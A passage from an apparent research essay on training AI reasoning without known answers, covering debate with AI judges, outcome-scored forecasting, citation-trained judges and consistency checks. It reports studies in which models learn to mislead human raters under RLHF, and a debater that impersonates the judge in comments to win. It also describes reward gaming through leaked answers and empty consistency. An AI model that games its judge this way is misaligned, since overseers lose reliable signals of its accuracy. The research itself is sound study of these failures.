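Any reward based on a judge's approval encourages persuasion, which does no harm as long as the easiest way to persuade the judge is to be right. Barnes and Christiano expected that, where nobody has the true answers, almost any system of incentives would favour the answer that sounds plausible to the supervisor over the one the model believes. There is now evidence of this. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually flawed. Alice's impersonations are the same failure with an AI judge.

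Persuasion may also be easier to learn than the subject itself. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over from training problems to new ones better than rewards from known answers did. Their explanation is that mathematical skills, such as solving equations, apply only to certain kinds of problem, while a judge's weaknesses are much the same everywhere. For example, a comment that pretends to come from the judge works in both algebra and geometry.

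A model can also fail to persuade a judge when it is right. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for correctly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, even though he could evidently recognise many wrong answers. The judge's verdicts may have changed too little in response to his arguments, or too unpredictably, for him to learn from them.

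Even the scoring rule can favour the wrong debater. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98 per cent chance of being true. One debater says 98 per cent, and the other says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to the debater who gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the overconfident debater wins 98 times out of 100. Their remedy is to score the stated probabilities so that the rare miss loses far more points than the frequent wins gain. But somebody has to find out whether the claim was true before that penalty can apply.

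Debate improves on simple approval because it rewards each model for exposing the other's tricks. If Alice pretends to be the judge, Bob can point this out. But Bob can use tricks too, so debate rewards the better argument only if exposing a trick is easier than inventing another. In the experiments so far, this has depended on the judge's ability, the length of the critiques and which model speaks last.

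### What a verdict means when nobody knows the answer

All these experiments used problems with known answers, drawn from mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, reading tests and settled facts about technology. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that their findings carry over to less clear-cut subjects. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question about their own work is whether it carries over too, and warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when there is no objective answer.

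Suppose Alice defends the revised argument from the previous section, that debate training would keep a judge accurate in philosophy, and Bob raises the objection about clashing moral intuitions. The judge votes eight times and sides with Alice six times, so her reward is 0.75. That is the share of votes she won from this judge with these two texts, not the probability that her conclusion is true. Nobody can check how often such verdicts are right in philosophy.

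Without an answer key, a verdict is only about as reliable as the judge's decision on the last point in dispute. The debate about prime numbers ends with one number that the judge can test, but the debate about philosophy might end with the question of how many philosophical disputes come down to a clash of intuitions, which the judge may have no idea how to answer. Prover-estimator debate has the same problem, because its guarantees assume that the human verdict in the last round is correct. If the judge leans towards one school of thought, both debaters will learn to steer the argument towards questions that the judge will decide by that bias, and training will reinforce it.

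A developer could instead ask the judge only whether Bob's objection succeeds against the argument as Alice stated it. That is closer to what a reward for reasoning should measure, and it can be checked. The expert ratings of critiques that Cooper and colleagues collected could serve the same purpose as the known answers in the mathematics experiment, kept out of training and used only to see whether the judge is drifting. If the debaters' rewards changed while the judge's agreement with the experts fell, the developer would know that a debater was exploiting the judge. None of the experiments described here tried this approach. It would also need a different reward for Bob, because under 1 − r he gains nothing by admitting that an argument is good, and in philosophy he would never run out of objections.

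Often the right conclusion about a contested question is that the evidence doesn't settle it. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. On the holiday question, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, and Bob would have to name an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. But a judge who accepts such pleas too readily will train models to call every hard question open. Irving and colleagues point out that developers will notice if debaters plead ignorance all the time, but may never find out that a debater should have pleaded ignorance and didn't.

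## Can evidence that arrives later grade an argument made earlier?

Some disputed questions eventually get an answer, because an election takes place or somebody runs an experiment, so a judge who can't tell which debater is right may only have to wait. A developer can take an argument written before the answer is known, have a model derive a probability from it, and reward the model according to what happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes this as extending verifiable rewards to questions that only later events can settle.

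Developers rarely wait for later evidence to arrive. A language model's knowledge ends at about the time its makers collected its training data, so anything that happened afterwards can serve as a future event.

### From an argument to a score

Take the argument that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy because critics expose errors that a judge would miss. A developer could grade it as follows:

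1. Fix a date and keep only what the author wrote before it.
2. Choose a question that the argument bears on and that later events settled, such as whether an experiment found that debate training brought a judge's ratings of philosophical arguments closer to those of experts.
3. Show a model the argument, but nothing from after the date, and ask for the probability that the answer is yes.
4. Reward the model according to how close its probability came to the outcome.

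The choice of question already loses something, because agreeing with a group of raters isn't the same as judging well.

The usual way to score the forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is minus the score. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

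If the true chance of the event is q, the average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Forecasters can't change q(1 − q), which reflects how unpredictable the event is. The other term, (p − q)², is zero only when the forecast p equals the true chance q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

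Some sensible-looking scoring rules favour exaggerated forecasts over honest ones. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, and the true chance of the event is 60 per cent. An honest forecaster would lose 0.48 on average, while one who said 100 per cent would lose 0.4. A model trained on that penalty would learn to round every forecast to 0 or 100 per cent.

### How little one outcome shows

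The Brier score rewards honesty on average, but a single outcome says very little about who was more accurate. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent, one forecaster says 60 and another says 50. If the event happens, the better forecaster wins by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it doesn't, the better forecaster loses by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The average advantage is

0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

So the worse forecaster gets the better score 40 per cent of the time, and the better forecaster's average advantage is about a tenth of what either can gain or lose on one question.

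The standard deviation of the difference is 0.2 × √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.098. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.098 ÷ √n. For the expected gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, √n has to be 19.6, which makes n about 384. In general,

n = 16 × q(1 − q) ÷ (p − q)²

| Forecast when the true chance is 60% | Average cost of the error | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
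| 55% | 0.0025 | 1,536 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 96 |
| 30% or 90% | 0.09 | 43 |

Even with 384 questions, the observed gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. The questions also have to be independent, because ten questions about the same election may provide little more evidence than one.

This matters less for training a forecaster than for grading an argument. Over 10,000 questions, a gap of 0.01 is about ten standard errors, so training can reinforce habits that help only a little on each question. But an argument about debate training might bear on only three or four questions that anyone will ever settle. Those outcomes can show that a forecast was badly wrong, but not which of two arguments is slightly better.

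### Training on real events

Several teams have trained models on thousands of outcomes. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, 2025) took yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting market whose prices serve as probabilities, and gave the model news headlines from before the forecast date. The forecasting company Mantic (*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Thinking Machines, March 2026) trained a larger model on background research that its search agents had gathered beforehand. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*AlphaBet*, 2026) had the agent do its own searching and forecast each event from several dates.

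| Source | Model | Training questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket, 100,000 generated | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Thinking Machines | gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000, generated | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 events on 3,965 event-dates | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The rows use different scales. Turtel and colleagues report the ordinary Brier score. Mantic's score is 0 for someone who always says 50 per cent and 100 for perfect foresight, so higher is better. Ye and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, and a forecast that spread the probability evenly across the outcomes would score 0.771 on their questions.

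All three models improved, and Mantic's did slightly better than the leading general models it was compared with. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the original model and the market.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues objected to yes-or-no questions because a model has an even chance of being right for the wrong reasons. They had a language model turn about 248,000 news articles into questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025 (Yulia Svyrydenko). About 52,000 questions remained after filtering. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained mainly on these got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size, on 302 questions from later months.

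The reward that Chandak and colleagues tried first led the model to answer "Unknown" too often. The model gave an answer and a confidence c, and scored 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer was right and −c² if it was wrong. If its best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right, giving that guess with 10 per cent confidence scores 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01 on average, while answering "Unknown" with zero confidence scores 0. With so little to gain from guessing, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers then added a full point for a right answer, which raises the average score of the same guess to 0.11. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still scores best on average by stating its true confidence. "Unknown" fell to about 4 per cent of answers, and accuracy rose.

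The training algorithm can also distort a proper score. The standard version of GRPO, the method that most of these teams adapted, compares several answers to one question and divides their differences in reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose the true chance is 60 per cent and the model's forecasts cluster around 60. When the event happens, raising the forecast by a point improves the score by 0.8 hundredths. When it doesn't, lowering the forecast by a point improves the score by 1.2 hundredths. These incentives balance on average, because 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.4 × 1.2. Dividing by the spread makes them equally large, and since the incentive to raise the forecast occurs more often, the forecast drifts towards 100.

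When Turtel and colleagues used standard GRPO without other safeguards, 39.3 per cent of forecasts were below 10 or above 90 per cent, compared with 7.9 per cent when they left out the division. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the model's probabilities worse, though it picked the right outcome about as often.

### How the forecasters compare with people

The best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on extrapolation. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters'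 predictions, complained in *Not So Fast* that its forecasters had stopped competing two years earlier.

A live contest that doesn't rely on the old baseline gives a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

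The exception most relevant to AI safety is AI progress, which top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Alexander counts as one failure a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematics problems.

### When the answer leaks

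Using later evidence to grade an argument depends on the model not already knowing the outcome. The most obvious way it could know is from its training data, so Ye and colleagues used only events from after their model's release. A model can also learn the answers instead of learning to forecast if it sees a question again after being scored on it, so Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once.

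Search is harder to control because, even when results are restricted by date, publishers update old articles and the ranking can reflect later events. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched fixed monthly snapshots of news and excluded anything from the month before the answer became known.

Questions can also give away their own answers. Over 40 per cent of the generated questions that passed Chandak and colleagues' earlier filters did so. A model trained on unfiltered questions got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for hints.

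Turtel and colleagues describe a subtler problem with questions that resolve before their deadline. Suppose a developer collects resolved questions in mid-2025, and one asks whether a minister will resign before the end of 2026. The minister has almost certainly resigned, because the question could not resolve to "no" until the deadline. A model could learn to answer yes to any question with a distant deadline, so the researchers restricted their test to questions whose original closing date had passed.

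Small leaks matter because the differences between forecasters are small. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Leaks appeared in 1.65 per cent of the system's search results. If leaks gave away the answers to 3 per cent of the questions, they alone would lower its score by about 0.003, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

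The selection of old arguments can also leak which ones were right. A developer looking for arguments from 2019 will mostly find the ones that people still read, and people may still read them because they turned out to be right. A model could then score well by trusting whatever it finds. To avoid this, the developer would have to sample from everything published at the time, including papers that few people still read.

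### A right forecast from a bad argument

Even without leaks, a forecast can be right when the argument behind it is bad. A model could give debate training a 70 per cent chance of working in philosophy on the grounds that philosophers enjoy arguing. If the experiment succeeds, the model earns the same reward as if it had reached 70 per cent by a sound argument. Over many questions, bad reasoning should earn less than good reasoning, but only if it leads to worse probabilities.

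Scoring forecasts against outcomes can miss some bad reasoning. Turtel and colleagues found that their better-calibrated version of GRPO produced explanations that switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. The Brier score depends only on the final number, so it didn't directly penalize these faults. They added separate penalties for gibberish and missing explanations. A scorer could also add points for the quality of the explanation, but that brings back the problem of judging reasoning.

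A forecaster can even do well without an argument. ForecastBench gives each system the current market price for some of its questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* in August 2026 that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price by more than chance could explain. On those questions, a system that copied the price would have been hard to distinguish from the best forecasters.

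A developer who wants to reward the argument has to measure what it contributes. One way is to keep the reader fixed and compare its forecasts with and without the argument:

reward = Brier score without the argument − Brier score with it

Suppose the reader puts the probability of an event at 40 per cent without the argument and 60 per cent after reading it. If the event happens, the argument scores 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, the reduction in the reader's squared error. If it doesn't, the argument scores −0.20. An advantage over debate is that persuading the reader of something false will usually lower the argument's score, because whether the event happens doesn't depend on the reader's opinion.

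Ye and colleagues ran the closest experiment, which tested whether training had improved their agent's search or its judgment. They gave the articles the agent found before and after training to four readers that couldn't search. Every reader did better with the trained agent's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Training had therefore improved both abilities, but judgment more than search. Part of the 0.06 gain didn't depend on the articles, since the trained model also did 0.035 better when it saw only the question.

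However, Ye and colleagues swapped articles and left out the agent's reasoning. Their experiment shows how to separate evidence from judgment, but not whether the judgment came from good arguments. The natural next step would be to swap arguments, and a developer could then delete one premise at a time. If the reader's forecast stays at 60 per cent without the premise about critics, that premise contributed nothing to the reward.

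Another option is to forecast an argument's steps as well as its conclusion. The argument about debate training implies that critics will point out errors in philosophical arguments, that judges will recognise these errors, and that the judges' ratings will therefore improve. An experiment could record all three. If the ratings improved but the critics had found no errors, perhaps because judges read more carefully when watched, the argument would be wrong even though it had correctly predicted the improvement.

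Credit is harder to assign across a long chain of work. Ye and colleagues also tried an agent that kept notes between forecast dates. It did slightly worse than one that started afresh each time, scoring 0.630 against 0.626 (lower is better). They suspect this is because the reward for each date went only to the work done on that date, so the agent got no credit for writing a note in March that improved its forecast in May. Research agents face the same difficulty when an early search becomes useful only much later. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) did find that an outcome reward can change how an agent searches. Their agent's search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question while its calibration improved by 30 to 40 per cent. That is more efficient, but an agent that stops after two searches may miss a study that contradicts what it has found.

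### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments are in some ways better than elections for grading arguments. An experimenter can isolate the cause that an argument depends on and run enough experiments to average out luck. AI research is especially convenient because many of its experiments run automatically and produce a numerical result.

In mid-2025, models were bad at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested them on 1,585 pairs of ideas with a common goal. Models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when they could retrieve papers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models on a similar task, with 11,488 pairs drawn from 724 benchmark leaderboards.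 Their predictions held up when the researchers paraphrased the ideas or changed their length and order, so the models had learned more than a preference for, say, the longer description.

Experience with similar experiments seems to help more than general ability in predicting results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested predictions on over 2,600 records of experiments in training and running language models. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27, and could help more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. Researchers in well-explored fields probably rely on such experience too. A good prediction may therefore come from remembering what usually works, with no argument about why it works.

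Progress on predicting exact scores is slow. In *TasteVal* (2026), a baseline that repeats the best score so far has an error of 0.561. The models' error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, roughly a tenth of the baseline's error.

Similar tests exist in other sciences. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, who conclude that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

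Replications, which repeat a published study with new data, come closer to grading the original argument. A model could read a paper and forecast whether its main result would replicate. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They found a significant effect in the original direction for 13, and other researchers' predictions beforehand were strongly related to which ones succeeded. So a forecaster can learn to recognise replicable results, either from the paper or from what experts know about its subject. But 21 outcomes are far too few to train on, and a replication tests the finding, not the conclusions drawn from it. For example, an experiment on 200 students may replicate while the paper's broader claim about the nature of human cooperation remains as doubtful as before.

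### How much of a contested literature ever resolves?

Most claims in a contested literature are never tested this way. For example, no event will settle whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. A developer could instead ask whether most philosophers will accept it in a future survey, but that would reward a model for predicting philosophers' opinions, much as a reward based on citation counts would reward it for predicting what people cite.

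Research on AI policy contains more testable claims, but many are conditional, such as claims about what would happen to safety if governments required licences for large models. If no government requires them, the forecast can't be scored. Even if one does, the outcome may mislead. Alexander uses the example of whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes only because a bad economy helps the Democrats win, whatever effect they would have on it. The outcome shows only a correlation, not the causal effect that a policy argument needs.

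According to Alexander, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now trying out causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Researchers can't reload the real world, so at best this will show how well a model forecasts causes in general.

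Even questions designed to resolve take a long time to do so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament of 172 questions on threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how they did on the 38 questions (22 per cent) that had resolved about three years later. The next batch resolves in 2030, and the questions about extinction run to 2100.

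### When both sides do the reading and still disagree

A follow-up project looked for near-term questions that could settle a long-term dispute. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued with each other. The worried participants spent a median of 31 hours on this, and the sceptics 80.

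The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried and sceptical groups barely converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants said the changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

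The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

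One result does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose METR finds these abilities, and everyone agrees that this finding is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each group's odds of catastrophe double. The worried group goes from 20 to 33 per cent and the sceptics from 0.12 to 0.24 per cent, so the gap in percentage points widens. To bring the sceptics up to 20 per cent, the evidence would have to be about 208 times as likely if catastrophe were coming, which would take nearly eight independent findings as strong as METR's.

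The two groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The worried participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted to see demonstrations. The groups hardly differed on some large questions. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, so the arrival of such AI would not show which group was right about the danger. They disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future (the median dates were 2045 and 2450), how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

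A reward could use near-term outcomes to grade parts of these arguments. If a case for AI risk depends on models soon being able to copy themselves, evaluations will show whether they can. But the two groups' dispute is about whether such a model would cause a catastrophe and whether society would stop it, and a judge would still have to grade those claims.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Someone who had forecast the last three years well was about as likely to be worried as to be sceptical, so the results gave no support for trusting whoever has the better short-run record.

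This is weak evidence at best that forecasting skill fails to carry over. With 38 questions, many about topics like hydrogen prices and carbon capture, the tournament could hardly have measured differences in skill precisely, and nobody knows yet whose long-term estimates are right. But it does mean that a developer would have no reason to expect that rewarding models for short-run accuracy would improve their long-range arguments.

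The tournament also suggests that such a reward might favour predicting that things will mostly carry on as before. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple programs, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. A model trained on questions like these would learn the same rule, which is a good one over three years, but the dispute about AI risk is largely about whether it will continue to hold. The same forecasters were most wrong where the rule failed. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

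## Can citations or self-consistency stand in for missing evidence?

When a question won't be settled until 2100, a developer could use two signals that arrive sooner. One is whether other researchers cite an argument, which takes a few years to find out. The other is whether a model's answers contradict each other, which a program can check the same day. Both signals are available even for questions that will never be settled, but neither directly measures whether an argument is sound.

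### Training a judge to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a reward for research ideas. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it has three stages:

1. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and labelled the more cited one as better. The gap had to be at least 8 citations and at least 30 per cent of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs.
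2. They trained a judge on the pairs. It reads both titles, abstracts and dates, reasons about them and picks a paper. The reward is 1 if it picks the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.
3. They used the judge to train a second model, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and an idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns 0.71.

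The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, picked the more cited paper in 82.7 per cent of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 69.7 per cent before training. An answer counted only if the judge gave it again when the two papers were swapped. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6 per cent without any special training. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, but scored only 70.6 per cent on biology preprints, a field it had not trained on.

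The evidence about the ideas is weaker. Three language models compared pairs of ideas, one from the trained model and one from the same model before training, and voted on which would get more citations. The larger trained model won 81.5 per cent of the time. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on the citation data, the model still won 73 per cent of the time. So the citation data added 8.5 points, and most of the improvement came from training against a language model's judgments, even without that data. The three voters had picked the more cited of two real papers 84.4 per cent of the time, which is some reason to trust them, but they may be less reliable about ideas from a model trained to win such comparisons. Nobody tested the ideas by carrying them out.

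Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, suspected that a judge trained this way responds to popular topics and to the phrasing of a paper's results. But when Tong and colleagues tested pairs matched for topic, and others matched for author and institution, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points. Kale and colleagues instead trained their reward model on research goals and ideas, without the results. It learned to sort ideas into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, and chose the correct class 48 per cent of the time.

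A second model was trained on this reward, and three language models again assessed the ideas it proposed. Their ratings all indicated that the training had helped, but differed on how good the ideas were. GPT-4.1 rated 82 per cent of them impactful and GPT-5.1 only 20 per cent. One idea that Kale and colleagues present as a success is a method for detecting faked faces. Its description includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although the method was only a proposal with no results.

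### What a citation count measures

One great advantage of citations over the expert ratings of arguments discussed earlier is that they come from thousands of researchers, most of whom know the subject. A single person gave more than half of those ratings. Tong and colleagues appeal to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

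Researchers cite papers they think are right, but they also cite papers because the topic is fashionable, because they need a method or dataset, or because they want to attack the claims. A paper claiming that debate training will improve judgment in philosophy might attract twenty rebuttals, each citing it, while a paper concluding that the question is still open gives people much less to rebut. A judge trained on citation counts would learn to prefer the first paper, even though it overclaims.

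The judge also has little chance to assess a paper's argument, because it sees only the title and abstract. In one published example, it correctly predicts that a paper on a training algorithm will get more citations than one on generating data. Its reasoning covers publication date, topic, practical relevance, research trends and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but none concerns whether the paper's conclusions follow.

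A sound argument can do badly simply because most of its readers dislike the conclusion. Suppose 100 researchers work on a question and each publishes one paper a year. Eighty belong to one school of thought and twenty to another. They cite a paper that supports their own school 30 per cent of the time, and one that supports the other school 5 per cent of the time. Two equally good papers then receive, in a year:

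- for the larger school, 80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 = 25 citations
- for the smaller school, 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.05 = 10 citations

The gap is 15 citations, or 60 per cent of the higher count, so this pair would pass both of Tong and colleagues' thresholds. Training on it would push the judge to rate the larger school's paper as better.

The problem is worst in small fields. In a large field, the smaller school may have its own subfield, so matching by subfield compares its papers with each other. In a small field, the schools have to share a subfield, and a few people can determine the citation counts. Ten colleagues who always cite each other give each of their papers nine citations a year, which exceeds the threshold of eight. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that citations may reflect community bias, institutional advantage and dominant paradigms.

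There is some evidence that citations reflect quality and not just popularity. Tong and colleagues tested their judge on submissions to a machine-learning conference, and it picked the paper with the better review scores 88.5 per cent of the time, up from 76.8 per cent before training. Popularity alone would probably not produce this, since reviewers score papers before most citations arrive. However, the test used only papers rated in the top or bottom tenth, and it left out the half of submissions on which reviewers disagreed most. It therefore shows that the judge can tell papers reviewers agree are good from papers they agree are bad, but not that it can judge a contested literature, which consists largely of the kind of paper the test left out.

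Citation counts are better suited to deciding what a research agent should read. If half the papers on a question respond to one objection, a report that leaves it out is incomplete, even if the objection is wrong. A developer could reward an agent for finding and discussing heavily cited works, counting citations separately within each school of thought so that larger schools don't crowd out smaller ones. This reward wouldn't influence which side the report takes.

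### Checking a model's answers against each other

Logical consistency doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the conclusion. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed testing for it in tasks where people can't tell whether a model's answer is correct. The tests found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. People can see that the judge made an error even if they don't know whether the defendant should get bail.

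ACCoRD, one of the three benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies this idea to conceptual questions. It asks a model for the probability of a claim A, and asks a separate copy of the model for the probability that A and B are both true. The answers should satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose the model gives a 10 per cent chance that some AI system is conscious, and a 15 per cent chance that some AI system is conscious *and* governments will recognise this by 2040. We don't need a theory of consciousness to know that at least one of these answers is wrong. Other constraints apply to preferences. For example, a model that prefers one policy to a second and the second to a third shouldn't prefer the third to the first.

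Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, and an automated pipeline checked them. Cooper and colleagues then approved 567 by hand, and only these count towards the index. The manual check matters because a faulty constraint penalises a model for being right. For example, if a question writer lists three election results as the only possible ones and forgets a tie, a model whose probabilities for those three add up to 99 per cent may be consistent.

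Cooper and colleagues treat a model's inconsistency on a set of questions as a good sign that we can't, by default, trust its reasoning about them. For a reward, it would be more useful if consistency showed that we could trust the reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because a model that answers consistently may still be wrong about everything.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

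Forecasting is a good place to test how closely consistency tracks accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested various models and prompts with ten kinds of consistency check. They measured each inconsistency by how much a bettor could earn by exploiting it. For example, if a bookmaker gives each of two rival parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, someone can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

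For a claim with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

violation = −2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The violation is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50 and 60 per cent give a violation of 0.010, and answers of 89 and 1 per cent give 0.057. Both pairs miss 100 per cent by ten points, but the second violation is larger because the same error matters more near certainty. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed more than half of these negation checks.

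The next table shows the correlation between consistency violations and the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

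Consistency predicted accuracy overall, though some checks were useless. Perhaps the conditional check works best because it is hard to pass without some idea of how two events are related. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the bettor's profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

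Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can make one of them less accurate, as an example in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) shows. A model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five. These forecasts contradict each other, because anyone who wins by five points has also won by one. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45 per cent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 per cent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less accurate.

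Their own method trains a small model to revise the forecasts of GPT-5.1. It sees a group of about seven related questions, with GPT-5.1's forecast and reasoning for each. The training rewards accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts, in roughly equal parts. On 1,587 new questions, it improved both accuracy and consistency:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of "probabilities must add up to 1" |
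|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Removing the reward for consistency left accuracy about the same, while removing the written reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. The two perfectly consistent methods did much worse than the full method, and one was less accurate than the original forecasts. Rewarding consistency therefore made the forecasts more consistent, which is useful to anyone acting on them, but had little effect on their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues could also reward accuracy directly because their training questions had known outcomes.

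### How to be consistent and say nothing

Without outcomes, a model could earn a reward for consistency with no knowledge at all. Suppose it answers 50 per cent to every question. Then P(A) and P(A and B) are both 50 per cent, which satisfies the ACCoRD constraint, and P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Another constraint catches it:

P(A and B) + P(A and not B) = P(A)

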